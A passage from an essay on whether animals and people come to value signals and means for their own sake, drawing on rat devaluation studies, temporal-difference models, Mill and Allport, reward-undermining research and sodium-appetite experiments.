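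Fear can spread in the same way. Rats first learn that a light predicts a shock, and then that a tone predicts the light. If the light then appears without the shock until the rats stop fearing it, they still fear the tone. Rigoli reads this as a sign that animals avoid such signals for their own sake, not only because of what they predict. Animals also avoid pressing a lever that turns on a signal for shock, and prefer options that produce a safety signal. But Rigoli notes that researchers have not shown that animals would still want the safety signal if there were no threat of shock.

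The temporal-difference rule predicts the lasting fear of the tone without assuming that the animal fears the tone for its own sake. In the earlier A–B example, V(A) is 0.9 and V(B) is 1 after long training. If the learner then starts at B repeatedly and finds no reward, V(B) falls to almost 0. V(A) stays at 0.9 because the rule corrects only the state the learner has just left, and the learner has not been back to A. The next time it goes from A to B, the prediction error is −0.9, and V(A) drops to 0.45. For the same reason, the animal would keep fearing the tone until the harmless light had followed it a few times.

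Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found a different reason why something far from the food might seem independent of it. Thirsty rats learned to perform two actions to get water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Then, for a single half-hour session, the same sequence earned sugar water. Eight rats got lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and eight got it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar.

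The next day the rats could perform both actions but earned nothing. Rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action, the one that had come just before the sugar, less than rats injected after a delay. The two groups did not differ in the first action. As with Rescorla's signals, the action further from the reward seemed unaffected by what had happened to the reward.

In a second experiment, all sixteen rats became ill straight after the sugar session. The next day, the experimenters removed the lever and the chain and gave half the rats sugar water in the chamber and the other half plain water. When the experimenters put the lever and chain back, the rats that had tasted sugar again since falling ill performed the first action less than the others did.

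The rats couldn't pull a chain or press a lever while they were tasting the sugar, so a cached value attached to the first action would not have changed. More likely, they had been performing the first action for the sugar all along, but with an out-of-date idea of how good it was. Balleine and colleagues argue that a rat does not learn from illness alone that the sugar has become unpleasant, and has to taste it again to find out.

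Balleine and colleagues suggest that whatever the rat touches just before the sugar becomes attractive in itself because of its link with the sugar. In their account, illness removes this attraction at once, which would explain why rats did less of the second action without tasting the sugar again. In other work by Balleine's group, a separate signal for food made rats do more of the second action but not of the first. Balleine and colleagues also consider that the first action may be associated with less striking features of the sugar, which take longer to become unpleasant.

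An animal can therefore keep working after devaluation because it hasn't found out how bad the outcome now is. This is unlikely to explain Burke's results, since the rats had two or three sessions with the pellets and ended up refusing them. But it is a good reason to be cautious about any experiment in which the animals fall ill once and never taste the food again.

### A stale estimate or an acquired reward?

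Rigoli describes two steps by which a signal could become an end in itself. First, the signal gains a cached value while food follows it. Then, when the animal later decides what to do, this value enters its reward function, and the animal aims for the signal as it would aim for food. Rigoli expects the objection that a reward function, by definition, doesn't contain cached values. He answers that if a reward function can be learned at all, learned values must be able to enter it.

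That is a fair answer to an objection about definitions. But a value the animal treats as a reward when choosing might still depend on food in the long run. The A–B example shows the difference if, after long training, the reward after B stops for good.

| Visits since the reward stopped | V(B) | V(A) if B was only a means | V(A) if reaching B is itself worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
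| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 1.175 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

As before, V(A) lags behind V(B). A, the more remote means, loses its value later than B, but both lose it. In the meantime, V(A) is an estimate that was once accurate and that the learner has not finished correcting.

In the last column, B is an acquired reward. Reaching B is worth 0.5 whatever happens next, so V(A) starts higher, falls towards 0.5 and stays there. The learner will keep choosing A as long as nothing better is available.

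V(A) falls by the same amount at each visit in both columns. An experimenter who watched only three visits would see the preference weaken in both cases and probably could not tell them apart, but by the tenth visit the difference is obvious.

Devaluing the reward doesn't by itself show whether an animal has come to want the signal for its own sake. Spoiling the reward elsewhere, without returning the learner to A or B, leaves every cached value in the table unchanged. So an attraction that doesn't depend on the food's current value may still fade once the animal has met the signal often enough without reward.

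Burke's tests lasted at most three half-hour sessions. Among the twelve undamaged rats in the amygdala experiment, the preference for the food signal grew stronger from day to day. This doesn't show that the signal had become a reward in itself, because Burke and colleagues measured preference as the difference between the two kinds of response divided by their total. A rat that makes 60 responses for the food signal and 40 for the other scores 0.2. If it later makes 30 and 10, it scores 0.5, although it is working half as much for the food signal. The score can also rise because the rat is still learning which response produces which signal.

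Longer tests count against Rigoli's interpretation. He reports that a signal gradually stops motivating choices when the animal meets it repeatedly without any primary reward. This is what should happen if the animal is correcting an outdated estimate of reward. If it had come to want the signal for itself, its motivation should level off above zero. The decline isn't conclusive, because a rat might also grow tired of a light. To test this, a second group could see the light just as often but still get food after it. If that group kept working for the light, boredom would not explain the decline.

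Rigoli could reply that animals can stop wanting something they once wanted for itself. Sugar is a primary reward, yet a single illness put Balleine's rats off it. Balleine and colleagues considered whether the rats simply took the sugar as a warning of more illness, but rejected this because the rats had to taste it again before they changed their behaviour. They thought the taste itself had become unpleasant.

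If the light stops being attractive because food no longer follows it, though, then it was a means to food, even if the rat was not thinking of food when it pressed the lever. Rigoli's evidence makes it plausible that a rat sometimes treats a signal as an end at the moment of choice, but it does not show that the signal has terminal value in the stricter sense of being worth having whatever it leads to.

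More training might change this. Rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food tend to keep pressing after the food is devalued, while those trained briefly do not. Rigoli points out that nobody had tested whether the same is true when the lever produces only a signal. Even then, the rats would also have to keep working through a long series of unrewarded signals to show that they want the signal for itself.

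### When the wanting seems to stop

According to *The Basic Findings In Classical Conditioning*, Ivan Pavlov discovered extinction when he stopped giving his animals food after a sound and they eventually stopped responding to the sound. In the A–B example, extinction erases almost all of the learning, so if the reward came back, the learner would have to start nearly from the beginning.

Real animals seem to keep more than that. A response that has disappeared in one chamber can come back when the animal meets the signal in another, which psychologists usually call renewal. It can also come back in the same surroundings after some time has passed, which they call spontaneous recovery. Rigoli mentions that some researchers explain both the same way, by treating the passage of time as another change of context. He adds that this may be why some fears are so hard to lose, even after a long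 time without danger.

Reminders can have a similar effect. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice took about 12 sessions to learn to respond for food and about 8 to stop once the food was gone. The experimenters then brought back the signal that had accompanied the food, and it revived the responding about as well alone as with food. On average, the mice made about 7 to 10 more responses, out of a possible 30, than at the end of the sessions without food.

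A temporal-difference learner could behave like this if its states included the surroundings, so that the same light in two chambers counted as two separate states. Omitting the reward in one chamber would then not lower the light's value in the other. The learner would also have to generalize to a new chamber more readily from the original good experience than from the later bad one. Otherwise, a light that had stopped predicting reward in the old chamber would not attract the learner in the new one.

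Rigoli suggests that a signal may keep its value even after an animal has stopped acting on it. If so, the fact that animals stop working for a signal is weaker evidence against acquired reward than it seems. But he says it is still unknown whether animals resume working for a signal in a new place, because most of the evidence on renewal concerns responses such as salivation. And if a rat did start working for the light again, it might only be because it expected food again.

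An experimenter could separate these possibilities by combining the two methods. The first step would be to make the rats averse to the food, the second to let them press for the light until they stopped, and the third to move them to a new chamber. If they began pressing again but refused the food there too, they would not be pressing for food. They might still be acting on an outdated estimate that they had corrected only for the first chamber, in which case they should eventually stop in the second chamber too, and perhaps have to relearn this in a third. If the light had become an acquired reward, they should keep pressing.

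## Do people turn means into ends?

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) made the classic argument that people turn means into ends, long before the experiments on rats. Mill defended the view that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. The obvious objection is that people also want virtue, and some want money they will never spend. Mill agreed, but answered that people first want these things as means to happiness and later want them for themselves, as parts of their happiness.

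Money is Mill's clearest case. He writes that coins have no more natural appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people at first want them only for what they buy. But money goes with getting what they want so often that people come to associate the two, until having money is pleasant in itself and lacking it is painful. Mill's evidence is that the wish to own money is often stronger than the wish to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money could satisfy fade. An old man who has lost interest in food and travel but still counts his savings every night resembles Parkinson's rats, which worked for the signal after they had stopped liking the sugar water.

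G. E. Moore called this contemptible nonsense in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked whether the coins themselves are part of the man's pleasant feelings. If they are not, a man who wants coins for themselves wants something other than pleasure, and Mill can no longer claim that people want nothing else. Mill could reply that he meant the pleasure of owning the coins, but then the coins are again a means to that pleasure.

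Moore's objection damages Mill's ethics more than his psychology. A man who once wanted money only for what it could buy may now want it even when he has nothing to buy, whether or not we call money a part of happiness.

According to Mill himself, habit could also make people seem to have turned a means into an end when they haven't. People can go on doing something from habit, he says, after they have stopped wanting it. The old man may count his savings every night only because he has done so for forty years.

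### The sailor and the sea

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the same idea the basis of a theory of personality. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that does not feed it once it is grown. Many psychologists of his time traced every adult motive to a few instincts, and Freud's followers traced most of them to sex.

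One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, and he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a workman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when nobody will praise him for a good one and the extra care costs him money. Allport also describes a mother who didn't want her child and at first looked after it only because she feared the neighbours and the law. She comes to love the child, and stands by it even when it grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

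These stories show that the first motive has gone, or at least is no longer needed, but they don't show what has replaced it. The banker may miss the company of a crew, or being young, in which case the sea is a means to something he still wants. The workman may take pride in his work, in which case he is still working for a reward, though nobody else gives it to him. Looking after a baby may have triggered an attachment in the mother that needs no learning. If so, she found a primary reward while acting for other reasons, and her fear of the neighbours did not turn into love.

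Allport's animal evidence has a similar weakness. He reports that rats that learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when full. But Rigoli describes a later experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food they had only ever eaten when hungry. When pressing produced no food, full rats pressed as often as hungry ones. Once it produced food again, the full rats soon stopped. Like Balleine's rats with the sugar water, they had been working for the food all along, so the old motive had not gone.

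In another of Allport's cases, an experimenter twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after the start, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation. The cleaning seems to have outlasted its cause, but it looks like a habit rather than a sign that the rats had come to value clean ears.

Allport changed his theory to answer an objection from the psychologist William McDougall. If practised skills turn into motives, McDougall asked, why aren't the most practised skills the strongest motives? People walk and get dressed every day but seldom do either for its own sake. Allport answered that a skill drives a person only while it is unfinished. Someone learning to drive is eager to do it, but with experience comes to use the car just to get to work. In his view, art, science and love hold people's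 interest for life because nobody ever finishes with them.

The answer handles McDougall's examples, but it makes the theory less distinctive. If the violinist is motivated by the gap between how she plays and how she could play, she may have a general wish to master things that happens to be directed at the violin. That wish would be a present motive in its own right, and playing the violin would be a means of satisfying it.

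### Money as tool and as drug

Money makes a better test than the sea, because coins and banknotes have little use except to buy things. Animals can learn to work for something similar. In the 1930s the psychologist Wolfe gave chimpanzees at Yale a machine with a heavy handle, and they could take one grape each time they lifted it. Wolfe then replaced the grapes with white poker chips and let the animals buy a grape with each chip later. They worked as readily for chips as they had for grapes. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite this study and two others as showing that chimpanzees relate a token to the value of a food and respond to the token and the food in much the same way.

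But the chimpanzees could still exchange the chips for grapes. An animal that wanted only grapes would also have worked for chips, so the experiment shows that a chimpanzee can learn to use a means, but not whether it ever treats a chip as an end.

*Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) describes two ways in which something of no biological use can become a strong incentive. A tool gets people things they have other reasons to want. A drug acts on a system that evolved for some other purpose and gives the satisfaction without the benefit, as saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't nourish. If money is only a tool, people should want it exactly as much as the things it will buy. Lea and Webley argue that the tool account explains a good deal of behaviour but leaves too much unexplained.

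Some of what it leaves unexplained is about perception. People in Britain remembered coins from before decimalisation as larger than the identical coins with decimal names, which were worth less after a decade of inflation. Some is about calculation. If a woman's salary rises by 2% while prices rise by 4%, she can buy about 2% less than before, but many people in this situation feel they have had a raise. Economists call this money illusion. Social rules also play a part. Young adults in Britain thought money was an unsuitable present for their mothers, even though a mother could spend it on whatever she liked, and they often found a book token acceptable when cash was not.

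All this is evidence that people don't treat money as a neutral instrument, but it is weaker evidence that they want it for itself. Someone who forgets to allow for inflation may want only goods and miscalculate what the money will buy, and a mother's dislike of getting cash from her son hardly suggests that she treats cash as an end. Lea and Webley also cite a brain-scanning study in which researchers offered people tokens for an online bookshop. Offers of an immediate payment activated regions linked to immediate reward, although the books would take days to arrive. They argue that a mere tool should not have this effect, but a learned forecast of reward can have it, as the monkeys' response to the light showed.

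The most direct evidence comes from currencies that lose their value, which is something like a devaluation experiment. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in a collapsed currency very fast, as they should if it was only a tool. The loss of interest is rarely complete, and there are many anecdotes of people who keep worthless notes for no practical reason. But a person may keep an old banknote as a souvenir or in the hope that it will be worth something again, and few people would work overtime to earn more of them.

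Even if money acts like a drug, it may not be a means that has become an end. Lea and Webley classify two earlier accounts as drug theories: Allport's, and that of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought that money gains its force by being paired with many rewards. They propose a different drug theory, in which money exploits human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. On that view, the miser's pleasure comes from an inherited tendency that coins happen to set off, and his history of buying things with them may matter much less than Mill supposed. Ainslie (2006), in *What good are facts?*, a reply to their article, agrees that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it buys but sees no need to derive it from such instincts.

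Skinner's theory predicts that a signal paired with both food and water should become more attractive than one paired with food alone, and that an animal should still work for it when it is not hungry. He thought this explained why people care so much about money, praise and high marks at school. Rigoli finds that experiments give these predictions modest support at best. He has suggested instead that how much something matters to a person depends on the number of settings in which it has brought rewards, so money should matter more to someone who has spent it in many towns than to someone who has used it in a single market. This idea has not been systematically tested.

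### What would a human devaluation test need?

A human version of the test on rats would need a new token that buys only one thing, such as a particular snack, because nobody can make a volunteer stop wanting everything that money buys. Volunteers would first learn what the token buys. Then, in another room with no tokens in sight, the experimenter would put them off the snack and check that they refused it. Finally, the volunteers would get a new task that earned the token, alongside an equally familiar token that had never bought anything.

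Testing people raises difficulties that testing rats does not. A volunteer who is full today may save tokens for tomorrow, so the tokens would have to expire at the end of the session, and volunteers would have to believe that they will. Volunteers may also keep earning tokens because they think the experimenter wants them to. As with the rats, the task would have to run long enough for an outdated estimate to fade.

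The devaluation experiments on which Rigoli builds his case used rats, and he notes that nobody has applied the procedure in research on children who learn by watching others. In one study from the 1970s, some children did as the experimenter asked, saw a visual signal and then got a reward, while others only watched this happen. Afterwards, both groups were more likely than a third group, who had seen neither, to do something that produced the signal, even when no reward followed. Both groups had become interested in the signal, but without a devaluation test, we can't tell whether they may still have been hoping for the reward.

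### Approval when nobody is there

Parents teach children with praise and scolding, but they aren't always present. A child who shares her toys only because it earns her a smile should soon stop when nobody is there to smile. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest in *Value Internalization* that a learner avoids this by building a model of the carer's approval and rewarding itself with the model's output when the carer is away.

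They tested the idea in a simulation. A learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid containing one green square and a few obstacles. Each step forward gives a reward of −0.045. While a simulated carer is present, reaching the green square gives a reward of 0.4, so a route of five forward steps yields a total of about 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. After the carer leaves, the same trip yields −0.225, and the learner does better to stay where it is. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon learned this, and its performance dropped to zero.

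The second kind of learner also trained a neural network to predict, from the situation and the action, how much the carer would give. Its total reward on each step was

E + P·S + (1 − P)·I

- E is the reward or cost from the environment.
- S is the carer's reward.
- I is the network's prediction of that reward.
- P is 1 when the carer is present and 0 when the carer is absent.

With the network supplying the missing 0.4, this learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose carer had stayed. It could also keep learning. After growing up with one obstacle in the grid, it practised alone with five, and ended up doing better with five obstacles than a learner that had stopped learning when the carer left.

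The model also worked for helping. In another version, the carer rewarded the learner when a second player reached a goal. A boulder blocked the second player's way, and only the learner could move it. After the carer left, the learner with an internal model kept clearing the path for the second player in grids it had not seen before.

In this simulation, the green square is fully an acquired reward, because the learner pursues it without expecting anything further from the carer. It lasts partly because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed it to. The learner always knows whether the carer is present, and it treats an absence as missing evidence rather than as a withheld smile, so nothing corrects its internal model while the carer is away. If the carer stayed but stopped giving rewards, the network would receive rewards of zero and could learn from them. If children work in the same way, a value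 should survive a parent's death better than a parent's indifference. The simulations contain no human data, so they show that such a mechanism can work but not whether children have it.

They also show how it can go wrong. When the network had only a twelfth of the usual training, the learner found a loop of movements that the network rated highly and kept repeating it. Its internal reward rose while its visits to the green square fell. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out a subtler problem with the boulder. If the carer rewarded the learner as soon as it had moved the boulder out of the way, which might seem more natural, a simple learner would come to value moving boulders, whether or not that helped anybody. It would have turned a means into an end by misreading what the approval was for. Similarly, a child whose parents always praise her for saying sorry might end up caring more about the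 apology than about the person she has hurt.

If the proposal is right, the accountant has developed a standard of her own from her parents' approval. She could then feel pleased with a neat set of accounts that her parents will never see and wouldn't understand. Allport's workman may also have developed a standard of his own.

### Wanting what other people want

Children learn from other people besides their carers. Rigoli proposes that people also adopt ends directly, by working out what someone else wants and starting to want it themselves, even if no reward follows and nobody approves. He calls this imitative incentive learning.

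Rigoli's best evidence is a study of children aged three to five. At first, giving them a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task had no effect on their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to get them. When the first children went back to a task, the discs improved their performance. They had never exchanged a disc for anything, and Rigoli concludes that they now wanted the discs as an end.

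That conclusion is too strong. A child who sees an adult handing out discs to other children has good reason to think the discs are worth something, even if she doesn't know what. She may also want one because the others have one, and then the disc is a means to being like them or to not being left out. To rule out the first explanation, an experimenter could let the children find out that the discs buy nothing, then see whether they keep working for them. The second is harder to rule out, though it would help to test children who would be alone with their discs and could not show them to anyone.

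Rigoli rejects several other studies that seem to support his proposal. In one, people chose between small payments soon and larger ones later. They then made the same kind of choices for someone else, learning after each one what that person preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their choices had moved towards the other person's. But the feedback may have worked as approval, in which case ordinary reward could explain the change. In another study, reading about someone trying to make money led readers to pursue money more, but only if they were already interested in it. Rigoli admits that this goes against his proposal, since people who didn't care about money should have become interested too.

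Both social routes start from something an onlooker can see, such as a disc or a green square, so neither explains by itself how anyone comes to care about tradition or generosity. Rigoli offers an explanation, explicitly as a guess. Suppose a young man has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents, and has come to value each of these. His brain may identify respect for tradition as what they have in common. He would then pursue it in situations where nobody has ever rewarded him, such as voting.

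The guess fits what the simulated learner did when it carried its carer's values into grids with more obstacles. But those grids still contained a green square to look for, and tradition has no such object. The young man's experience also fits more than one ideal. He could equally well conclude that pleasing his parents is what matters, and he would behave the same way under either ideal until his parents stopped attending services. Which ideal he has acquired would depend on how his brain generalises, and Rigoli leaves that to future research. Herd's account of values needs a route from a smile to a love of freedom, but that route remains a conjecture until someone tests it.

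### When a reward makes an activity less attractive

Several decades of experiments suggest that paying people to do what they already enjoy can make them enjoy it less. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. It is the opposite of what we would expect if pairing something with reward made people value it.

In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew and got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group drew and got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and watched through a one-way mirror. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 17% for those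 who had received nothing and about 18% for those who had been surprised.

Researchers have argued for years about how generally rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. Cameron and Pierce combined 96 experiments in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994) and concluded that reward does not reduce interest overall. They found a reduction only when people expected a material reward and got it simply for doing the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this average included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose. Their own analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, covered 128 experiments. Expected material rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting activity, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation when the reward was for taking part and by somewhat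 less when it depended on doing well. Praise increased that time for college students but had no reliable effect on it for children.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) answered with *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, which covered 145 experiments and separated interesting tasks from dull ones. Rewards increased interest in the dull tasks. They reduced interest in the interesting tasks when people expected a material reward that had little to do with how well they did, but not when the reward was for reaching a clear standard. The two sides therefore disagree about how common the harm is and whether rewards for good work cause it. Both accept that rewards can reduce interest under the conditions of the original experiment, in which the children liked drawing and could expect a certificate just for doing it.

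A simple pairing account doesn't easily explain that result. Suppose drawing is worth 1 to a child and the certificate is worth another 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one rewarded session should raise the value of drawing from 1 to 1.5. Without further certificates, the value should fall to 1.25, then 1.125, and so on towards 1, but never below it. A child who was promised the certificate already expects it, and so may learn nothing about drawing from it. That would explain why the promised certificate didn't increase interest, but not why interest fell to about half that of the other groups.

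The surprised children got the same certificate after the same activity, but they didn't lose interest in drawing. So the harm came from something about drawing *for* the certificate. Lepper and colleagues thought the children who expected it concluded that if they were drawing for the prize, they can't have liked drawing that much. Or drawing for a prize may have been less fun at the time, because the children were hurrying or thinking about the ribbon. A reward learner could lose interest in the second way, since a duller session would give it a lower reward to learn from. The first way requires the child to ask why she is drawing, and a cached value doesn't include the reason for an action.

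Either way, an activity that had been an end became more like a means. Allport had reported the opposite from industry, where workers who sped up for a bonus kept up the faster pace after it stopped. He gave no figures. The two findings may be compatible, because factory work is often dull and the later meta-analyses found the harm in activities that people already liked. Mill's coins and the unwilling mother's child also held no attraction in themselves at first. Reward may help create an interest where there was none, and may weaken an existing one by giving the person a different reason to act.

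## Can a preference change before there is any new experience to learn from?

In the experiments described so far, rats and children changed what they wanted after a new experience, such as an illness or the promise of a certificate. Wants also change with the state of the body. The smell of frying onions attracts someone who has missed lunch but may put the same person off an hour later, after a large meal. A reward learner can handle this if it has encountered the smell both when hungry and when full, because it can store a value for each state. A bodily state it has never been in is harder to handle, because it has no stored value for that state.

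Laboratory rats have normally never been short of sodium, because their ordinary food contains plenty of salt. They usually find very salty water disgusting, but drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to test whether a signal for very salty water could become attractive before the rat had tasted the water while short of sodium.

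### The salt lever

Researchers presented twelve rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. The first lever came out with a sound, and then a tube delivered salt water directly into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats rarely drink anything like it by choice. The second lever came out with a different sound and was followed by sugar water, while the third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

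One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or in the lever that predicted nothing.

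Later that day, the experimenters let the salt water follow the lever again. The rats now licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good, but the lever became no more attractive. Five days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction. The rats had enjoyed the salt water the last time they tasted it, so recent experience should have made the lever more attractive.

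A cached value can't change in this way. If each squirt of salt is worth −1.3, the lever's learned value also approaches −1.3, and averaging negative rewards can't produce a positive value. The temporal-difference rule could correct the value only after the rat had tasted the salt while short of sodium. Suppose the salt is now worth +1.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first taste would raise the lever's value from −1.3 to 0, and the second to 0.65. The rats should therefore have needed at least two tastes before the lever attracted them, but they approached it before tasting any. Storing a separate value for "short of sodium" doesn't help either, because a rat that has never been short of sodium has had no experience from which to learn that value.

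The rats must have remembered that the lever signaled salt, which a cached value doesn't record. Their brains must also have had some way to rate salt as good in a condition they had never experienced. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on these findings, suggests that an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem does this. A shortage of sodium can kill, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first.

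According to the essay, the experience also may not have been entirely new. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at times while growing up, and their food may have tasted faintly of salt. Similar earlier experience probably explains another puzzling result, in which thirsty rats seemed to know without learning that dilute sugar water was worth having. It may taste much like plain water, which they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. But in the salt experiment, any such early learning would have had to outweigh at least 50 disgusting mouthfuls.

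### An equation for bodily state

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed a way to add the state of the body to the temporal-difference account. The researchers were trying to explain an earlier experiment in which rats heard tones that predicted salt or sugar. They had recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum. These neurons normally fired at the sugar tone and not at the salt tone. But when the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as much at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

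In one version of their equation, the attraction of a signal at the moment it appears is

M = (r + log κ) + gV(s′)

- M is how strongly the signal attracts the animal, or repels it if M is negative.
- r is the reward that the animal has learned to connect with the signal.
- κ, the Greek letter kappa, stands for the state of the body. It is 1 if the body is in the same state as during learning, more than 1 if the animal now needs the reward more, and less than 1 if it needs it less.
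- g and V(s′) are the discount factor and the learned value of the next state, as before.

Another version multiplies the reward by κ instead of adding log κ. Zhang and colleagues use it for rewards that become stronger or weaker without changing from bad to good, as when hunger makes tasty food more attractive. The table applies both versions to the salt lever, using natural logarithms and assuming r = −1.3 and nothing of value after the salt.

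| κ | log κ | Attraction if log κ is added | Attraction if κ multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.61 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 1.39 | +0.09 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.61 | +0.31 | −6.5 |

With κ = 5, addition makes the repulsive lever mildly attractive, while multiplication makes it five times as repulsive. Multiplying by a negative number would change the sign but also reverse the order. If three salt solutions were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the worst one the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest solution is still the best.

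The equation shows that a learned value and a bodily state could combine to produce the rats' behaviour. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, because nobody can measure κ from a rat's blood, and choosing between the two versions requires knowing whether the sign will change. A lever that predicted a bitter taste might also have a learned value of −1.3, but a shortage of sodium shouldn't make that lever attractive. The brain therefore has to match each signal to the right need. Zhang and colleagues give each need its own κ, but say that future models still have to explain how each κ is matched to the right signals.

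The state of the body also affects only the next reward. Suppose a tone comes before a light and the light comes before sugar worth 1. With g = 0.9, the light has a learned value of 1 and the tone 0.9. If hunger raises κ to 3 in the multiplying version, the light's attraction rises to 3. The tone's attraction stays at 0.9, because the reward on the step right after it is zero, and multiplying that by 3 leaves it at zero.

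Some models replace κ with a measure of what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward as a movement towards the body's ideal state. In the simplest case, the reward is the distance from the ideal before drinking minus the distance afterwards. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a drink adds 3. A rat at 4 moves from a distance of 6 to a distance of 3, a reward of +3. A rat already at 10 moves from a distance of 0 to a distance of 3, a reward of −3. The same drink therefore changes from bad to good when a rat's sodium falls from 10 to 4, and the modeller doesn't have to choose a κ to produce the change.

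In this model, a simulated rat estimates a drink's benefit from its taste. The estimate starts above zero, so the rat doesn't have to learn from nothing that salt is useful. Lithium salt tastes much the same to a rat as sodium salt, and the simulated rats drank it just as readily, as real rats do. An action's value in these simulations changes only after the rat has performed it. The model therefore explains why the first taste of salt is good, but explaining why a rat goes to the lever before tasting any would require a further step.

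### Full rats that keep pressing for food

Rats sometimes fail to make a much easier adjustment, like the full rats mentioned earlier that kept pressing a lever for food they had only eaten when hungry. In 1992 Balleine tested such rats with a lever that no longer produced anything, and reported that they pressed less only if they had eaten the food while full between training and the test. Psychologists call this incentive learning, in which a rat has to eat the food in its present state of hunger or fullness to learn how good the food is in that state. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeated Balleine's finding, and also found that the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

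A rat short of sodium knows at once that salt is good, but a full rat doesn't know that food is less good. Robinson and Berridge think this is because signals and actions work differently. A signal brings the taste of salt to mind, and the brain evaluates that taste afresh according to the state of the body. But when a rat decides whether to press a lever for food, it relies on its memory of how good the food was.

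Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, found evidence that the brain handles these two processes differently. A sound that had come before sugar normally made rats work harder for sugar, but a drug that blocks dopamine receptors abolished this effect. In another experiment, rats that had learned to work for sugar when only slightly hungry tasted it after 23 hours without food. The next day they worked harder for it, even if they had tasted it under the same drug. Learning the sugar's new value evidently didn't require normal dopamine signalling.

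The distinction between signals and actions doesn't explain everything. Balleine's rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Full rats that had trained when hungry kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap, although opening a flap is also an action. Hungry rats that had trained when full pressed slowly but often went to the flap. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests that the difference depends on how close the outcome is. The salt arrived just as the salt lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for food still had to walk over and open the flap. The smell of food at the flap may also have contributed, but according to the essay, later experiments confirmed that incentive learning matters more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

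Rats can fail the test with salt too, so salt itself isn't the explanation. The essay describes an experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in which rats could reach salt water through one door and plain water through another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others it was the reverse. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and kept both doors shut. Rats that had pressed for salt pressed no more than rats that had pressed for water. The shortage made both groups press more, so it increased their activity without directing them to the action that had produced salt.

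Anthony Dickinson, who worked on many of these experiments, had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He began to feel ill only when he saw the stalls, and gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. He had set off expecting watermelon to be as good as before, and that expectation changed only when he encountered the fruit again.

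### Wanting and liking

Berridge uses "wanting" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean the pull that a thing or its signal exerts when an animal or a person meets it, as distinct from a considered desire based on what someone predicts they will get. Liking is the pleasure of having the thing, which researchers measure in rats by their licks and gapes. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats wanting, liking and learning as separable parts of reward.

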